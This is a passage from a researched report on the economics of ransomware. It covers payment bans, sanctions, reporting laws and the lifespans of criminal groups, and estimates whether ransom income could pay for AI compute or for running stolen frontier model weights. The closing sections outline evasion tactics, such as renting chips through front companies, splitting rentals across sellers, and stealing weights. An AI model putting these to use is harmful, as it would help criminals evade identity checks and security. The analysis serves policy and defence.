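Some organisations can't recover without a decryptor. The Home Office cites KNP, a British logistics group that blamed a ransomware attack for its insolvency in 2023 and the loss of more than 700 jobs. But being allowed to pay doesn't always save a company. The Home Office also cites Travelex, a currency-exchange firm that went into administration in 2020, about six months after an attack, despite reportedly paying about $2.3 million.

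Industry research from 2023, also cited by the Home Office, suggests that refusing to pay a ransom adds little to an organisation's costs on average. Total costs averaged $5.06 million, excluding the ransom, for organisations that paid and $5.17 million for those that refused. This comparison probably understates the cost of refusing, because organisations with good backups find it easiest to refuse, and a ban matters most to those without them.

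Hospitals are the hardest case for a payment ban, because a patient could die while staff rebuild the computers. In the British government's public consultation, 43% of respondents wanted exceptions and 40% didn't, according to the Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025). Supporters mostly wanted them for threats to life, critical services or national security. But an exception for emergencies would give attackers a reason to cause them, for example by putting patients in danger so that a hospital is allowed to pay.

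A desperate victim might also pay in secret. The Home Office thinks most reputable cryptocurrency brokers would refuse to help, but a victim could turn to a disreputable one, and some consultation respondents said a company might pay through its foreign parent. The criminals could then threaten to report the payment. That risk is a good reason to obey the ban, but a victim that has already paid would have a strong reason to pay again.

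The Ransomware Task Force, an expert group backed by the White House, agreed in 2021 that governments should discourage ransom payments but could not agree on banning them. Australia considered banning businesses from paying ransoms after several large attacks but dropped the plan, according to The Record's *Australia drops plans to ban ransomware payments in new national cyber strategy*.

### Sanctions and the group that kept changing its name

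Sanctions on a ransomware group make it illegal to pay that group, whoever the victim is. The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, set out the rules for ransoms in an advisory in October 2020 and updated it in September 2021. Liability is *strict*, so OFAC can fine a victim for paying a sanctioned person even if the victim had no way of knowing the person's identity. The same applies to an insurer or negotiator who helped. A victim may apply for a licence to pay, but OFAC refuses by default. It is more lenient with victims who report the attack promptly and cooperate with the police.

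Strict liability probably influences insurers and negotiators more than victims. A manufacturer may only ever deal with one ransom, but a negotiator handles many and could lose the whole business over one payment that violates sanctions. Negotiators therefore try to identify the attackers before paying, and a group they recognise as sanctioned loses many of the victims who would have paid. Sanctions on exchanges and hosts, by contrast, mainly raise a group's costs.

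The United States sanctioned the Russian group Evil Corp in December 2019, mainly for using malware called Dridex to steal more than $100 million through online banking. The group responded by making itself hard to recognise. Its ransomware at the time was called BitPaymer, but by mid-2020 it had a new program, WastedLocker, which it used against the navigation company Garmin. Researchers later linked the group to ransomware called Hades, Phoenix Locker, PayloadBIN and Macaw. PayloadBIN seems to have been an attempt to pass for a different gang.

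In 2022 the security firm Mandiant reported that attackers linked to Evil Corp had started using LockBit's ransomware. This disguised them even better, because LockBit had so many affiliates that a victim couldn't easily tell which one was behind an attack. In October 2024 the NCA named Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, a senior member of Evil Corp, as a LockBit affiliate. An American company that paid him could have broken the sanctions on Evil Corp while its negotiator believed it was dealing with someone else.

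The sanctions forced Evil Corp to write new software, and changing names also lost it the benefit of its reputation. Victims pay partly because they know that a group's decryptors work, and a group with a new name has no record to show them. But Evil Corp's members were still extorting companies years later, so the sanctions didn't end their business. A group that wants to keep a well-known name is more vulnerable to victims' fear of sanctions, as Conti was after it declared support for Russia.

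Britain hopes sanctions will expose ransomware criminals' identities, make ransoms harder to collect and weaken trust in the services the criminals depend on, according to RUSI's *UK Sanctions Implementation and Strategy Taskforce*. The Cabinet Office counts 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals sanctioned since 2024.

Enforcement against people who pay has been light. OFAC does not seem to have publicly fined any ransomware victim for paying a sanctioned group, and Britain opened its first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions only in 2026. Victims and negotiators have been responding to the risk of penalties that regulators have rarely, if ever, imposed.

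Britain had planned to require victims outside the ban to tell officials before paying a ransom. Officials could then have blocked payments to sanctioned criminals. The Home Office estimated that this would cost £18.3 million over ten years, more than any of its other options, and respondents to the consultation were divided over it. According to Martin, the December 2026 announcement did not mention the idea, and victims will have to disclose payments only after making them.

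### What a report is good for

A victim who reports a payment can tell investigators the date, the amount and the address that received it. Investigators need this information quickly if they want to seize the coins. In the cases that Gray and colleagues traced, LockBit affiliates passed on the operator's share within 24 hours, so a report three days later would arrive after the money had started to move. A late report would still help, because the ledger is permanent and a new address may link the payment to other attacks.

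Australia has gone furthest in requiring businesses to report ransom payments. Since 30 May 2025, businesses with a yearly turnover of at least A$3 million have had to report a ransom within 72 hours of paying it or learning that somebody has paid it for them, according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Factsheet ransomware payment reporting*. Operators of critical infrastructure must also report. The Record reported that the turnover threshold was expected to cover only 6.5% of businesses, but that these make up about half of the economy.

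At least 75 businesses and 19 infrastructure operators reported payments in the first eight months of Australia's reporting rule, or about 12 a month, according to iTnews' *Australia's big end of town is paying ransomware groups* (2026). These figures are useful because they don't come from a company that sells security services. But they probably miss many payments, because smaller firms don't have to report and the government spent the first months teaching businesses about the rule before moving towards enforcement. The maximum fine of A$19,800 is also small compared with a large ransom, so a company that badly wants secrecy might risk it.

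The Australian figures can't show whether companies are becoming less willing to pay, because the reporting rule doesn't cover victims who refuse. The government expects reports to increase as more businesses learn about the duty, so a rise next year wouldn't necessarily mean that more ransoms were being paid. Australian law also restricts what officials can disclose about individual payments. The Strategist's *Mandatory ransomware reporting* (2025) argues that the government should share what it learns to help other businesses manage the risk.

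The United States passed a stricter law, CIRCIA, in 2022, but its reporting duties haven't started, so there are no results yet. Covered organisations in 16 critical sectors will have to report a ransom payment within 24 hours and a serious cyber incident within 72 hours. Congress set those deadlines and left the cybersecurity agency CISA to decide who must meet them (Covington, *CISA town halls signal key cyber rule changes ahead*, 2026). CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026 (Paubox, *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House*, 2026), and it was still awaiting review on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

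Britain's planned rule would require medium and large organisations to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and to report again after 28 days. They would have to report whether or not they paid, so the data could eventually provide a payment rate for a whole class of organisations, which nobody has now. An earlier version would have applied to every victim. Leaving out small organisations saves them paperwork, but the data would probably miss many of the smaller ransoms.

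Reporting on its own doesn't take any money from criminals, so its value depends on what the police do with the reports. The Home Office concluded that even a duty to report payments in advance would not change much without enforcement or other measures.

### Before and after

The two American state bans have been in force for years, but nobody seems to have published a proper before-and-after study of either. The bans haven't stopped attacks. In 2024 the group RansomHub claimed to have stolen 100 gigabytes of data from Florida's health department, and published files after the state did not pay. Not paying is what the ban requires, but the case doesn't show whether Florida is attacked less often than it would be without the ban.

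A single state may have too few attacks to show whether a payment ban reduces them. Suppose criminals attack ten public bodies there in a typical year. The number would fall to seven or fewer by chance in about 22% of years, so a 30% drop after a ban would be weak evidence that the ban worked. A better study would compare public bodies across many states, with and without bans, over several years. It would also need data on who had paid before the ban, which public bodies had good reasons not to disclose.

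Comparing incident counts before and after a payment ban could mislead. Organisations reported 895 ransomware incidents to Britain's data-protection regulator in the first nine months of 2023 and 600 in the same months of 2024, a fall of a third. Britain had introduced neither a payment ban nor a new ransomware reporting law, but if a ban had begun in January 2024, ministers could have credited it with the whole drop.

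The effect of sanctions is also hard to isolate in the worldwide income figures. Ransomware income fell by more than 40% in 2022, the first full year after OFAC updated its advisory. Fear of sanctions may have contributed, especially in Conti's case, but income more than doubled in 2023 while the advisory was still in force. The payment rate has fallen a long way since 2019 in places without a ban, so any estimate of a new law's effect will also have to account for that trend.

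The Home Office admits it may be unable to tell whether the new measures reduce payments, because it has no reliable starting figure. It estimates that private organisations would make between 858 and 13,002 reports a year under a universal reporting duty. It put no monetary value on the benefits of any option. The government is putting the ban and the reporting duty into the same bill. If they start together, officials will have no compulsory reports from before the ban to compare with later ones. Starting the reporting duty a year or two earlier would provide those reports.

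For now, the main British evidence is opinion. In the consultation, 68% of respondents thought a targeted ban would reduce criminals' income and 60% thought it would deter attacks. The respondents chose to take part, and they did not include the criminals, who know most about what would deter them.

### The international pledge

The two-person team's profit would fall to zero only if nearly two thirds of would-be payers worldwide stopped paying. No country could achieve that alone, so a ban would work better if many countries adopted it.

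In 2023, 40 members of the Counter Ransomware Initiative, led by Britain, agreed that "relevant institutions" under their governments would not pay ransoms, according to the Home Office. The pledge isn't binding and doesn't apply to private companies. Governments were already among the victims most willing to refuse, as Ireland and Costa Rica had shown, so even full compliance would probably reduce criminals' income only slightly.

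The initiative has not clearly built on that promise. Its October 2026 summit ended without even a summary from its steering committee, and in November Pérez-Alonso questioned whether it still had enough momentum to keep up with the threat. The pledge didn't prohibit the millions in payments that law firms reportedly made to the Silent Ransom Group in 2026, and Britain's planned ban might not have stopped them either.

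## How long do ransomware groups last, and do they grow?

Most ransomware groups close within two years, but their members often keep working together under another name. If they split up, they can take their skills elsewhere. In 2020 nine groups each made at least five attacks on organisations in Australia, Canada, New Zealand or Britain. Eight of the nine have since closed, yet worldwide ransom income is about the same as in 2020.

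### How long a name lasts

*Examining the activities and careers of ransomware criminal groups* (Whelan, Bright and colleagues, 2025) studied 865 attacks in those four countries from 2020 to 2022. The median group was active for 1.36 years. Among the busiest 30% of groups, the median was 1.76 years, partly because groups that last longer have more time to carry out attacks.

Both figures are probably a little low because the attack data stop at the end of 2022, when Hive and Black Basta were still active, and the study lists LockBit's successive versions as separate groups. IBM estimates a similar average of 17 months, according to TechRadar's *The average ransomware group only lives for two years*.

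Chainalysis found a much shorter average life for ransomware strains, which fell from 265 days to 70 in 2022, according to The National's *Number of companies paying ransom to hackers decline study says* (2023). But a strain is a piece of software, and a group can outlast it by switching to another. Evil Corp used at least half a dozen strains while evading sanctions.

More recent data come from leak sites. Paganini (2026), in *Ransomware Operators Keep Business Hours. The Data Proves It*, reports that 178 groups posted at least five victims each over two years, and that 87 of them had stopped posting by the end of that period. The count leaves out groups with fewer than five victims, many of which probably disappeared even faster.

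A ransomware group can also recover after its reputation is damaged. LockBit's income fell by about 94% after the police raid of 2024, yet Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* lists it among four groups that together claimed 41% of victims in that quarter. Nobody seems to have published what LockBit earns now, and it has inflated the number of victims on its leak site before.

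### What the largest groups took

The table gives total ransoms, of which the operators usually keep about a fifth. FinCEN's figures cover 2022 to 2024 and include attempted payments. The Akira figure comes from a joint advisory by the FBI and other agencies, and the Cl0p figure comes from SC Media.

| Group | Active | What happened to it | Total ransoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conti | 2020 to May 2022 | Broke up after a leak | More than $150 million by January 2022 (FBI) |
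| LockBit | Since September 2019 | Raided in 2024, still active | More than $500 million by early 2024 (US Justice Department) |
| BlackCat | November 2021 to March 2024 | Operators kept a ransom and left | $395 million (FinCEN) |
| Hive | June 2021 to January 2023 | Police closed it | More than $100 million (US Justice Department) |
| Black Basta | April 2022 to early 2025 | Fell apart amid internal disputes | $138 million (FinCEN) |
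| Akira | Since March 2023 | Still active | $244 million by September 2025 (FBI) |
| Cl0p | Since 2019 | Still active | More than $500 million since 2021 (SC Media) |
| Qilin | Since September 2022 | Still active | No reliable figure |

American prosecutors say that Khoroshev, LockBit's administrator, personally received at least $100 million, a fifth of $500 million.

Conti and BlackCat seem to have reached about the same size at their height. Chainalysis put Conti's 2021 ransoms at $180 million or more. BlackCat's $395 million over roughly 26 months of activity from January 2022 averages about $180 million a year. Akira has averaged about $95 million a year.

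The number of attacks a group carries out is a poor guide to its income. FinCEN received reports of 376 Akira incidents and 353 BlackCat incidents, but the BlackCat incidents were worth more than three times as much.

That makes it hard to say what Qilin earns. *Qilin Dominates Ransomware Market* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that Check Point gives it about 16% of the market. The same share of 2025's $820 million in ransoms would be about $130 million a year. *Who Runs the Ransomware Group Qilin?* (Krebs, 2026) reports that affiliates keep at least 80%, which would leave the operator no more than $26 million. But the 16% may be a share of listed victims, most of whom probably didn't pay, in which case the estimate could be badly wrong.

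### From DarkSide to BlackCat

BlackCat may have been the third name for part of one team, after DarkSide and BlackMatter. DarkSide closed in May 2021, days after the Colonial Pipeline attack. BlackMatter appeared in July, and the security firm Emsisoft found that its encryption code nearly matched DarkSide's. CISA reasonably called BlackMatter only a possible rebrand of DarkSide, since criminals can sell or steal code. Hunters International, for example, appeared with code from another group, Hive.

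BlackMatter closed in November 2021, and BlackCat appeared the same month with newly written software. The evidence linking the two groups is about the people involved. The FBI said in 2022 that many of BlackCat's developers and money launderers had links to DarkSide or BlackMatter, but it published no details. Whelan and colleagues still describe the links as alleged.

### From Ryuk to Conti and its successors

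The connection between Ryuk and Conti is easier to check because it shows up in blockchain records. Ryuk's operators paused it in March 2020, about when Conti emerged, and both groups got into networks through Trickbot. Gray and colleagues found that known Ryuk addresses had sent money to addresses in Conti's leaked chats.

After Conti closed, its manager Tramp led Black Basta. Chainalysis found payments connecting Conti's leader, Stern, with Quantum, Karakurt, Diavol and Royal, according to The Record's *Ransomware revenue fell by 300 million in 2022 as more victims refuse*. The payments suggest that Stern worked with these groups, but they don't show that Conti turned into them.

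| Link | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| DarkSide to BlackMatter | Nearly matching code, close timing | Strong for the software, moderate for the people |
| BlackMatter to BlackCat | FBI statement about shared developers and launderers | Moderate |
| Ryuk to Conti | Public payment records, shared use of Trickbot | Strong |
| Conti to Black Basta | Leaked chats from both groups, a shared leader | Strong |
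| Conti to Quantum, Karakurt, Diavol and Royal | Payments traced by Chainalysis | Moderate |

Rebrands can make a team look smaller than it is. CISA and the FBI regard BlackSuit as Royal under a new name, but FinCEN lists the two separately, at $73.2 million and $69.8 million. Together they took slightly more than Black Basta.

### Why Conti broke up

Conti was in trouble before it took sides in Russia's war in Ukraine. In chats that leaked a few days after the message was sent, a manager told staff on 21 February 2022, three days before the invasion, that the boss had disappeared, the emergency reserve had not covered the last wages, and they should take two or three months off.

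Conti's declaration of support for Russia later that week made victims afraid that paying a ransom would break sanctions. According to TechTarget's *AdvIntel*, the security firm AdvIntel said that Conti had collected no ransoms since February. Nobody seems to have confirmed this extreme claim, but even a large drop in payments would have given affiliates a good reason to leave.

AdvIntel also thought that Conti's leaders had planned the closure. It said they set up or expanded smaller groups about two months beforehand, while a few people attacked Costa Rica to make Conti look busy. The security company Malwarebytes confirmed part of this in ThreatDown's *Conti ransomware group's pulse stops, but did it fake its own death?*, which reports that Conti announced its retirement to affiliates at the end of May and that its chat servers stopped at around the same time. This supports an orderly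 closure, but the claim that the Costa Rica attack was a publicity stunt rests on AdvIntel's private sources. Conti also demanded $10 million in that attack, so money is a simpler motive.

Conti's organisation of about 350 people, with its offices and recruiters, was gone, but Black Basta, BlackCat, Hive and Quantum took in many of its affiliates. Coveware's *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay, as Median Ransom Falls in Q2 2022* (2022) concluded that only the names had really changed, which may have been true for victims. Black Basta, the successor with the strongest evidence linking it to Conti, averaged about $50 million a year in ransoms, less than a third of what Conti took in 2021.

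### Careers

Some criminals outlast several groups. When a takedown in 2015 stopped Dyre, a program for robbing bank accounts, the remaining members of the group behind it moved to Trickbot. At least one developer who had worked on both programs later appeared in Conti's chats. DomainTools' *Mapping Hidden Alliances in Russian-Affiliated Ransomware* follows a man called Bassterlord from REvil to Avaddon, then LockBit, then Hive.

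Qilin's administrator, Haise, seems to have started with credit-card fraud in 2018 or 2019. He changed forum names, but when he applied to join the RAMP forum in 2022, its administrator recognized him from a Telegram username he had shared two years earlier under a different name. Researchers had collected RAMP's private messages by the time the FBI seized the forum in January 2026. Krebs used such traces to argue that Haise is a 36-year-old man in St Petersburg.

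Forums like RAMP are hard to join without a track record, so a criminal who wants to use an old reputation has to reveal an old name. The name makes it easier to continue a criminal career, but also to trace it. Being traceable may not matter much to Haise as long as he stays in Russia, and Krebs found that he had flown within the country but found no flights abroad.

### What stops a group from growing?

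Qilin listed 1,496 victims in the 12 months to July 2026, by Sophos's count, an average of 374 a quarter. Nord Security counted 363 in the following quarter. The counts come from different companies, but they suggest that Qilin has stopped growing, at least for now.

Ransomware groups seem to face a growing risk of police action as they get bigger, but not a fixed limit on their size. Lotem Finkelstein of Check Point told Maundrill that police would probably act against Qilin, because a single dominant group is easier to focus on than many small ones. LockBit, BlackCat and Hive all took $100 million or more before police broke into their systems, but Akira and Cl0p have also passed that figure and are still operating.

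Distrust also grows with size, since every extra member could leak or cheat. In August 2021, six months before the big leak, an unhappy affiliate published Conti's training materials and the addresses of some of its servers. If each member independently has a 1% chance of leaking something serious in a year, a group of 20 has an 18% chance of at least one leak, and a group of 350 has a 97% chance. A lawful company has the same problem, but it can sue the leaker and usually keeps its customers if its payroll becomes public.

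Qilin's quarrel with hastalamuerte over about $48,000 shows how much distrust can harm a ransomware group. He took the dispute to a forum and lost, according to a Nord Security researcher whom Palmer quotes, and then used his 90% offer to lure former colleagues away. His group, The Gentlemen, made 383 attacks in the third quarter of 2026, 20 more than Qilin. He might have left even if Qilin had paid him, but Qilin clearly had no contract that could have kept him.

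Good affiliates are scarce, and groups mostly get them from one another, so a group can become large within months and lose its affiliates just as fast. Aiden Sinnott of Sophos told Maundrill that Qilin grew because experienced affiliates arrived as LockBit, BlackCat and RansomHub were collapsing. RansomHub had grown in the same way. Its use rose by 66% in the second half of 2024, after the raid on LockBit, according to *Worldwide Ransomware 2024*, a report by CTIIC, an American intelligence centre. By April 2025 RansomHub had gone quiet.

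AI tools may loosen this limit. Finkelstein said the tools let affiliates work with less technical knowledge. But LockBit's new programme already had many beginners, and one of its 18 ransoms brought in most of its money.

### Where the profits go

Ransomware groups reinvest some of their income. Gray and colleagues identified $26.5 million in likely Ryuk ransoms, some of which reached addresses in Conti's chats, and concluded that leftover Ryuk money had helped to fund Conti. Conti spent heavily on wages and recruitment. According to IT World Canada's account of AdvIntel's research, it also took over small groups, whose leaders gave up their independence in return for more staff. These groups became Conti subsidiaries but kept their old names.

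Nobody seems to have measured what share of their profits ransomware groups reinvest, and operators have good reasons to take the money out. The founder of a lawful company can leave profits in it and sell the shares later. A ransomware operator can sell its code, as Hunters International said Hive had done when it bought Hive's, but the buyer can't be sure of also getting the affiliates or the reputation. BlackCat's operators cashed out by keeping one last ransom.

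A group also can't own money separately from its members. A company keeps its bank account when a director leaves, but a cryptocurrency wallet belongs in practice to whoever has the key. At a 20% commission, Conti's own share of its 2021 ransoms would have been at least $36 million, enough to pay wages for more than two years at the rate Gray and colleagues traced on the blockchain. Yet by the end of February 2022, its leader had vanished and it had failed to pay wages.

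More money might not have helped LockBit. Gray and colleagues found $466,143 in commissions in the 132 days that its leaked panel covers. If Khoroshev still had a tenth of the $100 million that prosecutors say he received, he had more than 20 times those commissions to spend on rebuilding. Money could buy servers and software, but it did not bring back the affiliates who had left.

### More groups, the same money

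The number of active groups has more than doubled since 2023, according to Black Kite's *Threat Actors Surge*. The table lists Black Kite's counts alongside Chainalysis's later estimates of ransom income. The averages are rough because Black Kite's reporting periods may not match calendar years.

| Year | Active groups | Ransom income | Average per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 61 | $1.25 billion | $20 million |
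| 2024 | 79 | $892 million | $11 million |
| 2025 | 96 | About $900 million (expected) | $9 million |

Black Kite's count of groups has since reached 146. If income stayed at $900 million in 2026, the average per group would fall to about $6 million, and operators would keep little more than $1 million of that.

However, few groups earn close to the average. FinCEN identified 267 kinds of ransomware between 2022 and 2024, and the ten highest-earning accounted for about $1.5 billion of the $2.1 billion in reported payments. In Black Kite's 2026 data, the top five groups still claimed 43.6% of victims. The extra groups are mostly small, and some are old teams with new names, so the count overstates the number of new criminals.

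Ransomware groups' income has been roughly level since 2020, before adjusting for inflation. American consumer prices rose by about 24% between 2020 and 2025, so in real terms the groups took about a fifth less from their victims in 2025 than in 2020.

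## Could ransomware income pay for frontier AI?

Ransomware income could not pay to develop frontier AI at 2026 prices. Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable models, spends as much on computing in about eight days as ransomware groups took from all their victims in 2025. But a single large group could afford to run thousands of copies of an existing model.

An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers called *weights*. Developers set the weights by *training* the model, which uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model takes far fewer chips. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone can download these *open-weight* models and pay only for the chips to run them. Most frontier companies keep their weights secret and sell access to their models. The cost to a ransomware group therefore depends on whether it wants to run an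 open-weight model, train a modest model of its own, or build frontier models as those companies do.

### How many chips would the money rent?

The usual yardstick for rental prices is the H100, an older but still common chip made by Nvidia. Customers of specialist cloud companies were paying $2.74 an hour for one in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was higher, at $3.53. The number of chips that a budget can rent for a year is

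**chips = yearly budget ÷ (hourly price × 8,760 hours)**

Conti in 2021 is the best-documented example of a large group. If it kept $36 million in commission, spent between $2 million and $19 million on running costs and lost a tenth to launderers, it had between $14 million and $30 million left.

| Yearly budget | Amount | H100s at $2.74 | H100s at $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ransoms in 2025 | $820 million | 34,200 | 26,500 |
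| All operators' 20% share | $164 million | 6,800 | 5,300 |
| Conti in 2021, after costs | $14–30 million | 580–1,250 | 450–970 |
| Average operator's profit | $1.1 million | 45 | 35 |

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres have the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s. That is 50 times what all the ransoms of 2025 could rent. The last row of the table uses the hypothetical operator from the earlier accounts, whose profit would rent less than a thousandth of OpenAI's computing power.

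On-demand H100 rentals were sold out from February to April 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, and contract prices rose from $1.45–1.95 an hour in October 2025 to $2.10–2.70 in April. By late November, servers were going unsold and rental rates were falling, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. But even if the price fell to $2.50 an hour, all the ransoms of 2025 would be enough to rent only about 37,000 chips.

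### Running a model that already exists

An *agent* is a continuously running session of a model that works through a task by itself, for example by writing and testing software. The number of agents that fit on one chip varies widely by chip model. According to Wccftech, Nvidia's figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, are 57.5 agents per chip on its newer GB300 and only 1.4 on the older H200.

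These are a manufacturer's results, and they depend on how fast each agent has to work. The benchmark, run by Artificial Analysis, sets speeds for this model from 20 to 180 *tokens* (short pieces of text) a second. NVIDIA explains that the GB300's advantage also depends on racks that join 72 chips. A customer who rents a few separate chips may therefore not get it.

The newer chips are expensive to rent. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B300, the processor in these racks, at $10.85 an hour in late November. At that price, a 72-chip rack costs about $6.8 million a year. The rack would run 4,140 agents at $1,650 a year each, or 19 cents an hour.

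The rental price used here may be too high. EconoTimes gives $9.52 for the closely related B200, while SemiAnalysis, which calculates its index differently, gives $3.68. If the lower figure is closer to what customers pay, running an agent costs less than half as much.

Even at the higher price, Conti could have rented two to four racks with its $14 million to $30 million, enough for between 8,000 and 17,000 agents. With H200s, it could have run fewer than 1,750 agents, even if H200s cost no more than H100s. The average operator could pay for about 650 agents with its profit if it could rent part of a rack. An affiliate could run 26 agents for a year on the roughly $42,900 it keeps from a typical ransom.

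Agents can run around the clock, so one rack would supply as many working hours as about 17,000 full-time employees, while Conti had around 350 people. This compares only hours, and an agent's hour may be worth much more or much less than a person's. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that an open-weight model completed demanding security tasks for about $1,000 each in a controlled test. At that price, the affiliate's share of one ransom would pay for more than 40 attempts.

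### Training a smaller model

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies, had to disclose their spending on research computing when they went public in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141 million in a year and Z.ai $216 million. Ransomware operators' combined share of the 2025 ransoms was $164 million, which falls between the two.

Most of this money paid for experiments, generating training data, and models that the companies never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final training runs for released models took 22.6% of MiniMax's total (about $32 million) and 12.3% of Z.ai's (about $27 million).

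The price of one training run depends on how many calculations it needs:

**cost = calculations ÷ calculations per chip-hour × price per chip-hour**

A chip of the H100's generation can perform at most 989 trillion calculations a second, but never reaches that in practice. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% of the maximum for the main part of training. At 25% and $2.74 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁵ calculations costs about $31 million, roughly what MiniMax spent on all its final runs in a year. At 15%, it costs $51 million.

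A group with Conti's peak income could just about have paid for a training run of this size, if it knew exactly what to train and got it right the first time. It would also have needed researchers who could design and carry out the run, and Conti struggled to retain ordinary programmers on $2,000 a month.

A developer that follows others should need fewer experiments, because it can learn from what the leading companies have already tried. MiniMax's figures fit this, since the company spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI did. Z.ai's figures don't fit, and Denain and Wu rightly say that three companies are too few to settle the matter.

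Training a model from scratch would make little sense for most criminal purposes. The new model would have to be better than the free ones already available, and for the $31 million cost of one training run, a group could operate a rack of DeepSeek agents for four and a half years.

### What frontier companies spend

The most expensive training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI estimates charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that costs were growing by a factor of two to three each year and expected runs of more than a billion dollars by 2027. A tenfold rise in a little over three years is at the slow end of that range.

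On these figures, the whole ransomware trade might be able to pay for one frontier training run a year. But the cost estimates spread the price of the hardware over its working life, so a group that rented chips at market prices would probably pay more. It would also have to pay for all the work that comes before the final run. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and only about $500 million of that went into final runs. The ransoms paid in 2025 would have covered 16% of the $5 billion.

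A frontier company has to pay to run its model for customers as well as to train it. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of its revenue, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). All the operators' commissions for 2025 would have covered about a day and a half of that spending. OpenAI has committed to spending even more, about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI.

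In 2023, ransomware income could have covered Anthropic's computing bill almost three times over. Ransomware groups took in about $1.25 billion that year, while Anthropic spent $433 million on computing, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Since then, Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold each year, and ransomware income has shrunk.

AI companies can grow this fast partly because they spend money from investors and lenders, who expect to share in later income. The leading companies plan infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their current profits, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). A ransomware group has no shares to sell, and no court would make it repay a loan, so it can spend only what it has already collected.

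Developing a frontier model costs more than any known ransomware group has earned. A group wouldn't need Anthropic's whole budget, since it has no paying customers to serve, but it would still have to pay for development.

### Next to the largest technology companies

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets in 2025. That year's ransoms equaled 0.2% of this amount, or about 18 hours of the companies' spending. The four companies' plans for 2026 add up to as much as $740 billion, based on figures Fortune published in October. If ransomware brings in $900 million this year, that will equal about 0.12% of the $740 billion.

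Counting chips gives a similar answer. At $10.85 an hour each, all the ransoms of 2025 would have rented about 8,600 of the newer chips for a year. Epoch AI counted 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s at the end of 2025 and estimated that they made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The ransoms would therefore have rented about 0.1% of the total.

Building would be even harder than renting. A data centre that draws one gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI. Ransoms paid in 2025 wouldn't have covered a year's operating costs, let alone construction.

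Ransomware groups can't compete with these companies for the world's supply of chips. But the ratio is a poor guide to how much harm the money could do, because an attacker with 4,000 agents needs only one rack. The companies are building for huge numbers of users, and much of their spending has nothing to do with frontier models. Some of it goes to leases and power contracts for future data centres, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

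The ratio also overstates what ransomware could spend on a training run, because the $820 million is split among many affiliates and more than a hundred rival groups, which are unlikely to pool their savings.

### Renting chips without a real name

Even a group with enough money would have to find a company willing to rent it the chips, and a company that reserves thousands of chips for one customer will want to know who is paying. Contracts of three months or longer usually require about 25% in advance, according to SemiAnalysis. For one rack for a year, that comes to $1.7 million. A group could pay this in laundered money through a front company, much as Conti got Cobalt Strike through a legitimate company.

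Buyers barred from the chip market have still made far larger purchases. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved about $3 billion of AI chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That is more than three times what ransomware took in during 2025. But the smugglers had advantages that an online group lacks, including warehouses, shipping companies and buyers who could operate openly once the chips arrived.

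Rented chips stay in the provider's building, so if someone identifies the group renting them, it can lose all of them within a minute, along with the money it paid in advance. The group could reduce this risk by renting a few chips each from many sellers under different names. That would work for AI agents, which can run separately from one another, although each agent would cost more to run if the sellers couldn't offer whole racks. It would work badly for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly over very fast connections.

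Identity checks are therefore a much better defence against criminals who want to train a large model than against those who want to run an existing one. Running a model takes only a few chips, and an order that small looks like thousands of others.

### Stealing instead of buying

Ransomware groups already break into networks, so they might prefer to steal computing power rather than pay for it. But AI chips are expensive to use, and their owners monitor spending. Running agents on someone else's 72-chip rack for a week would use about $131,000 worth of rental time. A large company might not notice that for a while, but stolen capacity is unreliable for anything that has to keep running. Most hacked office computers don't have suitable chips.

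Stealing a frontier model's weights would save far more. The thief would skip the research and the training run, which cost billions, and pay only to run the model. The file could be small enough to steal. A trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight takes up about a terabyte, and the affiliate Azazel took several terabytes from his victims. But an AI company should be much harder to rob than a typical ransomware victim, and it has more reason to watch for unusual transfers of its most valuable file.

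Running one agent on a stolen frontier model would cost roughly $18,000 to $95,000 a year at the rental prices above. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the AI chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro. The full study behind their article estimates that the same chips could run 33 million to 171 million agents using frontier models, so each frontier agent needs roughly 11 to 58 times as much hardware. Conti's income after costs would have paid for between about 150 and 1,600 frontier agents.

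On these rough estimates, a large ransomware group could never have afforded to develop a frontier model, but it could have afforded to run hundreds of copies of a stolen one. Whether such a group could use frontier AI therefore depends much more on the security of the model weights than on the price of chips.

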